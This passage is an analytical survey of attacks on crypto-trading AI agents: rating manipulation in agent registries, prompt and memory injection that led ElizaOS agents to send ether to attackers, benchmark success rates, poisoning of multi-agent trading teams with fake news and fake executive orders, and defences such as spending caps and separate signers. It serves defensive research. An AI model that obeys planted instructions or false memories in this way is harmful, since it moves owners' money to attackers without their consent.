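Some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out to users, so an empty identity is not necessarily a fraud. One account on Base passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to different addresses. But bulk registration makes the totals a poor guide to the number of agents. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that the first 10,000 registrations took 7.7 hours and belonged to 394 wallets. Liu could retrieve a readable description for only 72 of the registrations.

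The ratings also cannot be meaningfully averaged, because some reviewers scored out of 5, others scored out of 100, and hundreds of entries on Base recorded revenue instead of a score.

A single new rating can also move an agent's average to any target. If the agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* brings the average to *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. The contract accepts far larger numbers.

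Capping ratings at 100 stops this trick, but an attacker can still submit several top ratings. Raising the average of *n* existing ratings from *m* to *t* takes *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) ratings of 100, rounded up. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four ratings of 100 to reach 90. In practice the median agent needed only one, which cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

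Xiong and colleagues point out that this cost on Base is 259 times smaller than the payments the median agent had received. Those payments came to only about 70 cents, so a thief has little reason to forge a reputation for that amount. The danger would grow if agents began to use the same ratings to decide on large payments.

The evidence of manipulation in the table comes from Xiong and colleagues, who traced which account first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source. They excluded smart contracts as sources, but an exchange can also fund unrelated customers from one ordinary account, so some flagged reviewers may be independent. The largest groups are more suspicious because their members reviewed long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels.

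Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. The manipulation appears to be real, but Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone lost money by trusting a manipulated score.

Few of these ratings seem to come from other registered agents. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis posted on an Ethereum research forum, found that ordinary accounts gave most of the feedback and that interactions between agents were rare. Some of those accounts may belong to agents that never registered.

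### A wider count in August 2026

Jin and colleagues counted identities, payments and tool services together in what they call "Web4", an internet in which agents with wallets do business on their own account. On 3 August 2026 they found 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains and 527,270 ratings, as well as 11.64 million x402 settlements on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049 in total.

To measure tool services, Jin and colleagues counted identities that advertised a connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets models use outside software. They found 20,922, about 5 per cent of all identities. They then sampled 605 wallets linked to such identities on three networks and found that 445 had sent at least one successful transaction since January. At least 15 per cent of the transactions were trades on decentralised exchanges, but the researchers could not identify the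 type of more than half.

Identities, ratings and tool services were concentrated on different blockchains. BNB Smart Chain had 62 per cent of the identities but 2 per cent of the ratings. Base had 11 per cent of the identities and 79 per cent of the ratings, while Celo, a smaller network, had the most tool services. Growth in one of these figures is therefore weak evidence of growth in the others.

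Jin and colleagues conclude that x402 supports an active payment market. They removed duplicate records but did not test whether buyer and seller belonged to the same cluster, so their figures cannot show how much of the market is real. They found five sellers for every buyer, whereas Ling and colleagues had found about four payers for every recipient on the same network, and neither paper explains the reversal.

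Some totals that should have grown were lower in the later count. Xiong and colleagues counted 50,985 identities on Base in May, but Jin and colleagues counted 40,591 in August. The count of ratings on BNB Smart Chain dropped from 29,444 to 11,705. The most likely reason is that Xiong and colleagues read the blockchain records directly, while Jin and colleagues took totals from a public interface to the registry.

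### Consequences for security

If an agent picks its trading partners by their average rating, an attacker can steer it towards a thief by spending less than a cent. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, because a single extreme rating cannot move it to an arbitrary value. The median helps only if honest ratings outnumber fake ones. An agent on Base has about four ratings on average, so an attacker could outnumber them with five fake ratings for about 1.4 cents.

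They also propose requiring proof of payment with each rating. Singh likewise considers a rating with a receipt much stronger than one without. But the x402 data show how cheaply someone can produce receipts by paying themselves. A receipt is useful only if the payment was a significant expense for the reviewer or went to someone the reviewer does not control. Ling and colleagues showed that more than half of the money they studied went to recipients the payer controlled, and they could not determine whether the rest did.

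Reviewers could instead put down a deposit that they lose if a dispute shows they lied. This would make large-scale fraud expensive, but it would also discourage honest customers from rating a 5-cent purchase.

Even genuine ratings can mislead buyers, because an agent's owner can sell its identity along with the ratings or replace the model behind it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an identity also specify the operator, the software version, the permitted tasks and the wallet's authority. Buyers could then see when any of these changed.

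The inflated counts also make it hard to say how dangerous these agents are, because an incident rate needs a denominator, such as the number of agents in use or the amount of money they handled. If thieves robbed ten registered agents, that would be about 1 in 17,000 of all the registrations Xiong and colleagues found, but about 1 in 1,200 of those with a valid file and a listed service. A loss of $100,000 in x402 payments would be 0.2 per cent of all the value Ling and colleagues recorded, 0.5 per cent of their upper estimate of independent value, and 53 per cent of their lower estimate.

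An operator who inflates the count therefore makes the technology look safer as well as more popular. Even an accurate count of registrations and payments would not be enough, because a trading agent can lose its owner's money in a token swap without registering under ERC-8004 or making an x402 payment.

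## How a false message becomes a signed transaction

An attacker can take money from an agent's wallet without the private key, by changing what the model reads.

### What the model reads

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a 2025 study by Atharv Patlan and colleagues at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, divides everything a model reads before a decision, its context, into four parts:

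*c* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*)

In this simplified description, an agent's context consists of the user's prompt (*p*), external data such as prices, web pages and social media posts (*d*), the agent's fixed knowledge (*k*), and the history of its conversations and actions (*h*). The model gives each possible sequence of actions a probability based on this context, and the agent carries out the most probable one. The outcome then becomes part of the next context, so one bad decision can influence later ones.

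An attacker adds text to the agent's context to make a harmful action the most probable one. Suppose a user wants an agent to pay a supplier one ether.

| Attack | Part altered | Supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | *p*, the prompt | The attacker writes to the agent as if they were its user and asks for the ether. |
| Indirect prompt injection | *d*, external data | The agent opens a web page about the supplier, where the attacker has hidden a request for payment. |
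| Memory injection | *h*, the history | The agent's stored records falsely state that the supplier has a new address. |

Patlan and colleagues call all three context manipulation. They do not list an attack on *k*, although someone who can edit an agent's configuration could change that too. For a trading agent, *d* is especially hard to protect because it comes from many sources. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists data feeds, the descriptions attached to smart contracts, and messages from other agents.

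All three attacks then follow the usual route from the model's choice to the wallet's signature, but they differ in how long they last. A planted web page usually affects the agent only while the agent is reading it, but a false memory can affect it whenever the software retrieves that memory, even long after the attacker is no longer active.

### Two attacks on ElizaOS

Patlan and colleagues gave an ElizaOS agent an account on the social network X and a wallet on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose coins have no value. The agent's job was to post and answer replies. One reply asked it to transfer 0.001 ether to an address, and it did. The researchers repeated the attack on the main Ethereum network, where the agent sent them real ether. They were testing their own agent, so the attack demonstrated a weakness but was not a theft.

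The plugin that signed the transfers had no rule against paying strangers. The researchers stopped this attack with a defensive prompt that marked text from X as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it. But if the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, no defensive prompt they tried on X blocked the attack. ElizaOS puts past transactions into the context, and the attacker's request looked routine next to a genuine transfer.

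The second attack planted a false history in ElizaOS, which kept one history for all its users, sessions and platforms. The researchers posted a message on the chat service Discord. It contained invented past exchanges, laid out like the agent's own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the coins to the attacker's address. The transfer took place on Sepolia, a test network, so no real money moved.

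The request on X was genuine, so a filter that checked only that conversation would have found nothing wrong. The attack did not require access to the agent's database. An attacker with that access can write the false record directly, as the researchers did with another agent on a test network.

Each attack involved only one agent, so interaction between agents did not cause the failure. The false record reached a second user because users on different platforms shared the agent's memory.

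### CrAIBench

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of 166 blockchain tasks and 685 attack cases, to measure how often such attacks succeed. Most tasks take several steps, such as looking up how much ether the user last staked (locked up to earn a return) and withdrawing the same amount. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as buying a different token or changing a vote.

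The researchers ran the 135 multi-step tasks, with 564 attack cases, on four models from 2024 and early 2025. They tested each model with three system prompts (standing instructions from the developer): a standard prompt, a security prompt that warned about risky instructions in data and memory, and a confirmation prompt that told the agent to get the user's approval before any transaction. All three also marked retrieved text as data.

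The table gives attack success rates across all the multi-step cases. "Prompt" here means indirect prompt injection.

| Model | Prompt, standard | Prompt, security | Prompt, confirmation | Memory, standard | Memory, security | Memory, confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 58% | 18% | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 29% | 5% | 95% | 77% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% | 13% | 78% | 64% | 46% |
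| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 1% | 1% | 75% | 51% | 40% |

Memory injection worked better than prompt injection in every comparison, even though the test favoured prompt injection. The injected prompts addressed the user and the model by name and were labelled important, while the false memories had only a neutral introduction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four models, resisted almost every prompt injection but followed three-quarters of the false memories under the standard prompt.

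The confirmation prompt appears to be the best defence, partly because agents did less overall when given it. Without an attacker, GPT-4o completed 90 per cent of the tasks under the standard prompt and 19 per cent under the confirmation prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's completion rate fell less, from 93 to 75 per cent.

### Why fine-tuning did better than warnings

A defensive prompt relies on the model to notice something suspicious. A false memory is harder to spot than a stranger's demand for money in a web page because it looks like the agent's own record of what its user wanted. Some of the false records in CrAIBench also included a claim that the user had already approved the action, which undermines an instruction to ask for approval.

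Fine-tuning builds the defence into the model by training it further on chosen examples. Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with added memory injections and 3,000 ordinary requests. The attack success rate fell from 85.1 per cent to 1.7 per cent (two of 121 cases). The agent did what the user asked despite the attack in 85.1 per cent of cases, up from 44.6 per cent. Defensive prompts blocked only about 30 per cent of attacks on the same model.

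These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested fine-tuning only on the 31 single-step tasks, which are easier because a model can often succeed by following the request and ignoring its memory. That would not work when the user asks to withdraw "the same amount" as last time, because the agent needs its memory to find the amount. The training examples also contained the type of attack used in the test, and an attacker could switch to a different one.

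### Newer models and tests

CrAIBench may overstate the danger because the researchers placed the false record directly among the memories the model was about to read. In practice, the agent first has to store the text, and its software has to retrieve it at the right moment.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured these steps separately. The researchers put one malicious instruction into the result of an agent's tool call and followed the agent through later office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna and the A-MEM memory system stored the instruction in 99 per cent of runs and retrieved it in 90 per cent of later tasks. It acted on the instruction in 23 per cent of the tasks where it retrieved it, or 21 per cent of all later tasks.

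The results depended heavily on the memory system. With Graphiti, which usually returns short facts rather than the full source text, the agent retrieved the instruction in 33 per cent of later tasks and obeyed it in 8 per cent. When a second model refined the attack by trial and error, the obedience rate rose to 44 per cent with A-MEM but only to 9 per cent with Graphiti. Attacks also worked less often when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, because the planted text had to compete with them.

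The choice of model also matters. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six current models as a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. The documents they read contained 150 planted items per model, such as a false payout account for a supplier. Motwani counted how many items later caused a wrong action, first with no defence, then with labels marking which memories came from outside, and finally with software that enforced the labels.

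| Model | No defence | Labels only | Enforced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Most of the difference between the models arose when they decided what to remember. Llama saved something from every planted document. The other models rejected most of the documents that gave blunt orders but accepted more of those that read like ordinary business news, which suggests that a careful attacker would imitate such news. Motwani used simple, fixed texts and regards the rates without enforcement as lower bounds.

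Labels worked much better here than the security prompt did in CrAIBench. The models here are newer, and the labels are more specific. The software marks particular memories as untrusted according to where they came from.

A model that resists attack in one test can fail in another. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, placed an image on a shopping page that asked the agent to remember a seller and rank it first in future. Claude Haiku 5.5, which did very well in Motwani's test, later gave the attacker's preferred ranking in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 2.5 per cent after a clean image. Ranking a seller is less alarming than paying one, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. The tests also used different agent software.

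Wang and colleagues ran their main test on the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once an agent had stored a malicious rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59 to 76 per cent of later tasks, depending on the model and agent software. On average, it both followed the rule and finished the user's task with no visible sign of trouble in 56 per cent of cases. A user who checks only whether the task is done would miss these attacks. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) found that emails could silently plant memories in every model and agent framework it tested, and that prompts and filters reduced the problem but did not remove it.

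There is less evidence about current models with crypto wallets. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model ten wallet tasks each, six of which contained an injection. Both ignored a false invoice and a fake trading pool, but tried to deposit money in a fake bridge (a bridge is a service that moves coins between blockchains). By its own account, the Haiku agent also tried to follow two other injections, but a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked it. The agents knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

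Newer models therefore resist crude attacks much better than those of 2025. They still have difficulty when a false message closely resembles a true one, and an owner cannot tell in advance which messages will fool a particular model.

### Keeping the key behind the limits

Ordinary code can limit how much the agent spends, regardless of what the model outputs. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends placing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. If the limit is in the agent's own software but the key is available elsewhere, an attacker may be able to bypass the limit.

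The first requirement is therefore a separate signer, a service that holds the key and signs only transactions that pass its checks. Coinbase keeps the keys to its agent wallets in its own systems and applies spending limits before each transaction.

A separate signer makes the other limits hard to bypass, but adds little protection without them. ElizaOS kept the key away from the model, but its plugin still signed the attacker's transfer. The agent also cannot pay anyone while the signer is out of service.

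### How a daily cap bounds the loss

Suppose a wallet holds $10,000 and an attacker gains full control of the agent at 23:50 on Monday. The owner notices and stops the agent 60 hours later, at 11:50 on Thursday. Without a limit on transfers, the attacker could take all $10,000 in the first one.

Suppose the signer enforces a cap of $200 per calendar day. The attacker can take $200 late on Monday and another $200 on each of the next three days, $800 in total. In general, the loss is at most the smaller of the wallet's balance and *nC*, where *C* is the cap and *n* is the number of cap periods the attack overlaps.

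A rolling cap counts the previous 24 hours instead of starting again at midnight. The attacker could then take $200 at 23:50 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, but would have to wait until Thursday night for more, so the loss falls to $600. Adding a weekly cap of $500 would reduce the loss to $500. A limit of $50 per payment would not change the total, but the attacker would need more transfers, which gives the owner more chances to notice.

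This calculation depends on which assets the cap covers. Circle offers caps per payment, day, week and month, with a default of 100 USDC a month, but they cover only USDC and EURC, its euro stablecoin. An agent that also holds ether could lose all of it without reaching the cap.

Token allowances create another gap. An allowance lets another address, usually a smart contract, take up to a set amount of a token later. Circle counts the full amount of a new allowance when the agent grants it, but does not cancel old ones. Anyone who controls an address with an old allowance can use that allowance without going through Circle's checks.

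A spending limit can also fail because of how it is coded. If the signer ignores payments still in progress, an attacker could submit two payments of $150 at once and have both pass the $200 check. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, avoids this by including reserved amounts in the total. But it also approves a payment if any one of the owner's policies allows it, so a forgotten emergency policy with a $5,000 limit would make the $200 limit useless.

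Circle requires an emailed code before anyone can set a new policy, so planted text alone should not be able to raise the cap. This protection is much weaker if the agent can read the mailbox that receives the code.

The main drawback of a cap is that it also blocks large legitimate payments. If an attacker uses up the day's allowance, the owner cannot pay anyone until it renews. A trading agent can use up its allowance through ordinary trades, because every trade sends money out even if something of equal value comes back.

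Ghosh therefore capped the loss on trades instead of the amount traded. In one test, a dishonest trading pool took about 1.8 per cent of each swap, too little to trigger the check on single transactions. A loss budget of $5,000 per session limited the attacker to between $4,530 and $4,760 in nine of ten runs, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without the guard. In the tenth run, the guard refused the first swap. But fees and price movements also used up the budget, which blocked nine of 200 ordinary transactions in a separate test. The budget also resets with each new session.

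### Approved recipients and simulation

A list of approved recipients would have stopped both ElizaOS attacks, provided the attacker's address was not on it. It suits an agent that pays the same suppliers every month, but it hinders one that looks for new tokens or services.

Lists of approved contracts can also be less strict than they appear. Circle lets owners choose which contracts an agent may call. If the owner approves the USDC contract, the agent can grant a USDC allowance to anyone, unless the owner also restricts recipients.

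*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends that software take the details of a transaction from the user's confirmed order, not from the conversation. A false memory then cannot replace an address the user has confirmed. This does not help when an agent chooses its own trades, because no user has confirmed the details.

Transaction simulation means running a proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and checking the result before signing. It can show that a swap would return almost nothing, even if the contract looks legitimate. Ghosh compared simulation with an approved list in 140 harmful and 120 ordinary scenarios.

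| Check | Harmful cases stopped | Ordinary cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulation and a spending policy | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| The same, with conditions enforced on the blockchain | 93.6% | 97.5% |

Simulation missed all 50 cases in which the attacker changed something between the simulation and the transaction. In some of them, the agent paid in a token whose issuer could take a fee from every transfer. The fee was zero during the simulation, and the attacker then raised it to between 30 and 90 per cent. The wallet sent the right amount, but the recipient received only part of it.

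Ghosh's solution is a wallet that is a smart contract and checks the outcome as part of the transaction. If the recipient gets too little, the whole transaction is void. At an ether price of $2,500, this adds about 10 cents to $3 to the fee on Ethereum, which is small for a large trade but far too much for a five-cent purchase.

Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the percentages do not predict how well the guard would work elsewhere. The approved list scored well partly because most attacks used unknown contracts. The reasons for the failures are more informative than the totals, especially for simulation, whose result can be out of date by the time the transaction runs.

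A second model is not a reliable replacement for these checks. When Ghosh asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review transactions in a smaller set of 60 attacks, the model stopped 58 per cent, with or without the simulation results. Without those results, it approved two of five attacks that relied on a contract its owner could later change. It approved all five when given simulations that showed no problem.

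### When a person has to approve

In CrAIBench, the confirmation prompt instructed the model to seek approval, but a false memory could lead the model to act as if approval had already been given. A signer that waits for a message from the owner's phone does not rely on the model to determine whether the owner has approved. Patlan and colleagues suggest this kind of separate-channel confirmation only as a last resort, because frequent requests defeat the purpose of automation.

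In Motwani's test, with enforced labels and no attacker, the agents completed 86 per cent of requests correctly without involving the user. The user had to confirm or supply each outside fact once, the first time an action depended on it, and the software then treated it as coming from the user. When the labels were not enforced, three of the more careful models prompted the user more often, because the software merged the user's answers with untrusted memories and the models stopped relying on those answers.

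The protection also depends on how carefully the person checks. When the simulated user refused every false request, no attack succeeded on any model. When the user approved half of them, the attack success rate for Llama rose to 15 per cent, while it stayed at zero for the three models that never proposed a payment based on an untrusted memory. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer when the agent asked for a detail, but a real user might look up a supplier's account number in the same false email that misled the agent.

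An owner can reduce the number of requests by approving small payments automatically, as *AESP* does with any payment that fits a policy. An attacker who keeps each payment small enough then does not have to deceive a person, and the loss depends on the cap.

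## How false information travels through a team of trading agents

Some trading systems split the work among several agents, so the agent that reads a false message is often not the one that decides the trade. The message has to pass through other agents' summaries, debates and votes before it can affect a trade. These steps could weaken its influence, because other agents bring other evidence, or strengthen it, because a claim looks better supported once a second agent has repeated it.

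### From a news story to a trade

TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, copies the division of labour in an investment firm. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, used it as the model for a study of how false signals enter such a team and whether they survive to the final decision. The work passes through four roles:

1. Analysts each read one kind of material, such as prices, company accounts, news or social media, and write a report.
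2. Two researchers debate the reports, one arguing for buying and the other for selling.
3. Traders with different attitudes to risk turn the debate into a proposal.
4. Risk managers check the proposal and make the final decision to buy, sell or hold.

Suppose a fake article says that Apple's profits beat every forecast. The news analyst reports excellent results, the researcher who argues for buying cites that report, and a trader proposes a purchase. The risk manager now has a report, an argument and a proposal in favour of buying, all based on one fake article that the risk manager may never have seen.

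### Five attacks and how often they worked

Na and colleagues tested the agents on bitcoin and the shares of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla over the 61 trading days from January to March 2026, for a total of 305 daily decisions. The models' training data ended before this period, so the models could not have memorised the prices. In this part of the study, the agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, or its smaller version.

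The researchers considered two kinds of attacker. An outsider has no access to the system but plants false content on websites that the agents read. An insider can change the prompt of one agent in the team. Both want a particular decision, either "buy" or "sell".

To measure success, they compared each decision under attack with the "clean" decision the team made without one:

attack success rate = *F* / *A*

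Here *A* is the number of attackable decisions, those where the clean decision differs from the attacker's target, and *F* is the number of these that the attack changes to the target. In the clean run, the team bought 122 times, held 103 times and sold 80 times. An attacker who wants it to buy therefore has 183 decisions to change. False news changed 35 of them, a success rate of 19.1 per cent. Dividing by all 305 decisions would give 11.5 per cent, which would make the team look safer only because it often bought without the attack.

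| Agent attacked | Attack | Attacker | Success, aim "sell" | Success, aim "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Fabricated stories replace 10% of its articles | Outsider | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social media analyst | Hidden instructions follow the text of 10% of its posts | Outsider | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | New instructions make it argue for the target whatever the evidence | Insider | 41.9% | 53.3% |
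| Trader | New instructions make it do the opposite of what the evidence suggests | Insider | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | A fake executive order suspends the usual risk rules and pushes the target | Insider | 95.5% | 98.9% |

The rates also depended on the team's existing assessment of an asset. The team never bought Tesla in the clean run, and false good news changed only 4.9 per cent of its Tesla decisions, compared with 54.5 per cent of the attackable decisions on Microsoft.

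Adding more false news helped the attacker only modestly. When the share of fabricated articles rose from 10 to 40 per cent, the success rate for "buy" went from 19.1 to 28.4 per cent. With 80 per cent of articles fabricated, it was 30.6 per cent.

### Why the risk manager was so exposed

In the attack on the risk manager, the attacker could put text directly into the agent's prompt, and no other agent reviewed the decision afterwards. These advantages have little to do with the role, so the table is not good evidence that risk managers are the most easily misled agents.

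The trader's result suggests that the second advantage matters a great deal. The researchers completely replaced the trader's standing instructions, which gave the attacker even more control, but the risk manager still reviewed the trader's proposals and the attack had the lowest success rate of the five. Na and colleagues think the risk manager may have filtered out the bad proposals, though they did not test this separately. The trader attack was also harder by design, because it always had to turn a purchase into a sale or a sale into a purchase, whereas the other attacks could also succeed by turning a "hold" into a trade.

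An experiment could separate these explanations by using the same attack text on every role, or by giving a different agent the final decision. The study did neither, so its percentages apply to five specific attacks and cannot be used to rank the roles by how easy they are to fool.

The fake executive order was in the risk manager's input and left its standing instructions unchanged. An outsider might therefore achieve the same effect by getting an analyst to copy such an order into its report, though the researchers did not test this. If it worked, it would be more worrying than any result in the table, because it would combine the outsider's easy access with the final agent's authority.

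### Four ways to combine three reports

For the second half of the study, Na and colleagues reduced the team to three analysts, who covered the market, social media and news. They attacked one analyst at a time and varied how the team turned three reports into one decision. They then devised a score for how much of a false signal each structure should preserve:

signal preservation score = (1/(1 + *k*))(1 − *p*)

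In this formula, *k* is the number of stages that combine or revise the reports before the final decision, and *p* is 1 if the team votes and 0 if it does not.

| Structure | How the team decides | *k* | *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One decision agent weighs all three reports | 0 | 0 | (1/1)(1 − 0) = 1 |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next, and the last one decides | 1 | 0 | (1/2)(1 − 0) = 0.5 |
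| Hybrid | The analysts revise their reports after reading each other's, and the team then averages them | 2 | 0 | (1/3)(1 − 0) = 0.33 |
| Decentralised | The analysts vote, and the majority wins | any | 1 | 0 |

The score is based on the assumptions that every extra stage dilutes a false report and that a majority vote completely discards a single false report.

Like the earlier attack on the trader, the attack on the market analyst replaced the agent's instructions. With GPT-4.1, the attacks had the following success rates.

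| Analyst attacked | Aim | Decentralised (0) | Hybrid (0.33) | Linear (0.5) | Centralised (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Social media | Sell | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| Market | Sell | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| News | Buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Social media | Buy | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Market | Buy | 9.5% | 45.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% |

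The results followed the score perfectly when the attacker wanted the team to sell. But when the attacker wanted it to buy, voting changed from the safest structure to the most exposed, for both news and social media.

### How one false vote wins

Voting protects a team only if the honest analysts agree with each other. Suppose an attacker has deceived the news analyst into voting "buy".

| Market analyst | Social media analyst | News analyst (deceived) | Decision |
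|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | Buy | Hold, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Buy | Hold | Buy | Buy, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy, by 3 votes to 0 |

In the first row, the honest analysts outvote the false report. In the second, they disagree, and the false vote creates a majority for buying. In the third, the two honest votes would have led to a purchase anyway, so the attack does not count as successful. The attack therefore succeeds when exactly one honest analyst already favours the target.

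At least one honest analyst voted "buy" on 44.6 per cent of the attackable days, almost the same as the 44.2 per cent success rate for false news. If two analysts each voted to buy on only a quarter of days, independently of each other, there would be at least one buy vote on 1 − 0.75² = 44 per cent of days. Votes to sell seem to have been much rarer. The voting team sold only once in 305 clean decisions, so an attacker who wanted a sale could seldom get the second vote.

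With two of the three analysts compromised, the success rate for the news and social media attacks rose to 68.7 per cent. It did not reach 100 per cent because a compromised analyst does not always vote as the attacker wants. For the same reason, the attack on the market analyst succeeded in only 9.5 per cent of cases with one analyst compromised and 12.9 per cent with two.

A team could require all three analysts to agree before it buys or sells. One false vote could not then override an honest analyst's objection, but one deceived analyst could block every trade.

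### Where the score fails

The assumption that voting discards a false report fails when the vote is split. The other assumption, that extra stages dilute the report, failed when Na and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. False news intended to make the team sell succeeded in 29.0 per cent of cases in the hybrid structure and 16.7 per cent in the centralised one, although the score predicts a higher rate in the centralised one. This is probably because the honest analysts read the false report during the revision round and worked it into their own.

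In the Qwen teams with linear and hybrid structures, an attack on the market analyst that was meant to increase purchases reduced them instead, a reversal that a score between 0 and 1 cannot represent.

The researchers report a strong correlation between the score and the average success rate, 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen. Each figure rests on only four points, one per structure, and the researchers designed the score after seeing the results. Across all 240 individual combinations of model, structure, attack, target and asset, the correlation was only 0.18. They acknowledge this and call the score a rough guide. It helps in understanding why structure might matter, but not in choosing a structure.

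A second study, Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), found a different order. It fed fabricated news to three kinds of team that traded US shares. The attack changed 9 per cent of decisions in a "star", where several analysts report to a central trader, 28.5 per cent in a linear chain and 74.5 per cent in a team whose agents debated. The star resembles the centralised structure, which ranks as the most exposed on the preservation score. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Wang and Saxena counted any change in the action or amount, even if the attacker had not sought it. Still, a structure's label is a poor guide to its safety. In all three teams, the false story appeared in the output of an intermediate agent. Where the attack failed, it failed because the final trader did not act on the story.

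### Are teams safer than single agents?

Na and colleagues also tested a single agent with the same model and inputs, a comparison that most security studies of multi-agent systems leave out. When attacks were meant to cause a purchase, the single agent did worse than every team.

| Model | Single agent | Range across the four teams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% | 29.1% to 48.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.9% | 60.1% to 82.2% |

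So the teams have the same weakness as a single agent, but on average it is less severe. The improvement is substantial for GPT-4.1 and small for the worst Qwen team. It has been shown only for attacks that push agents to buy, because the researchers did not publish the same comparison for selling.

In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by measuring the false signal at each stage. They filled part of a social media feed about Apple with consistently negative false posts and recorded how far the agents' numerical forecasts moved. When 15 per cent of the posts were false, the social media analyst's forecast fell by 0.78 on the study's scale. The coordinator, which combined the analysts' reports, lowered its forecast by 0.41. At 75 per cent, the falls were 1.41 and 0.59. The coordinator also had reports on news and company accounts,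 which apparently offset only part of the effect.

The single agent in this study had the same three sources, but the false posts reduced its return by 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points over the month. They reduced the ordinary team's return by 0.6 to 4.4 points, and the returns of two teams with more elaborate structures by at most 1.3 points. In one of these, one coordinator looked only for reasons to buy, another looked only for reasons to sell, and a third weighed their findings. In the other, three coordinators each compared a different pair of sources, and then a final one discounted the outlier.

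These designs look promising, but the evidence covers only Apple shares in November 2021. The main model, GPT-4o-mini, came out in 2024 and may have learned during training how those shares moved that month. The attacker also posted the same kind of message throughout and did not adapt to the defences. Sua and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model and found the same broad pattern, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to GPT-4o-mini.

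### Plain lies work better than hidden orders

An attacker can change a trading agent's decisions by feeding it false information, without giving it any instructions. In tests on a single GPT-4o-mini agent, Wang and Saxena found that text telling it to ignore its rules changed 14 per cent of decisions, while fabricated market information changed 62 per cent. Two short posts, one about the arrest of a chief executive and one about a finance chief resigning over inflated revenue, changed the decision for all 15 shares every time. A filter that looks for instructions would miss such posts because they contain none, and the agent is doing what its owner asked when it reacts to them.

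The agent judged these stories largely by their style. In one test, removing either the named source or the urgent wording from the report of the arrest cut its success rate from 100 per cent to zero, although the claim was the same. Genuine breaking news also has named sources and urgent wording, so a filter that removed them would make the agent ignore real events too. Burying the false story among 240 ordinary headlines did not change its success rate.

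Better models offer only limited protection. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45 per cent of cases when the researchers tried five of their strongest attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item that came in a separate block marked as adversarial, but changed its decision in 46 per cent of cases when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline. A test that labels the attack can therefore miss a model's vulnerability.

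In a separate paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three newer low-cost models a position of 300 shares and one unsourced report of an investigation into the company's accounts. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, usually the whole position. Wang and Saxena also tried a prompt that imitated a trading team, with analysts' summaries and a risk manager who urged the trader to protect its capital. For each false headline, DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. A cautious risk manager may be of little use against false bad news, because selling looks like the cautious choice.

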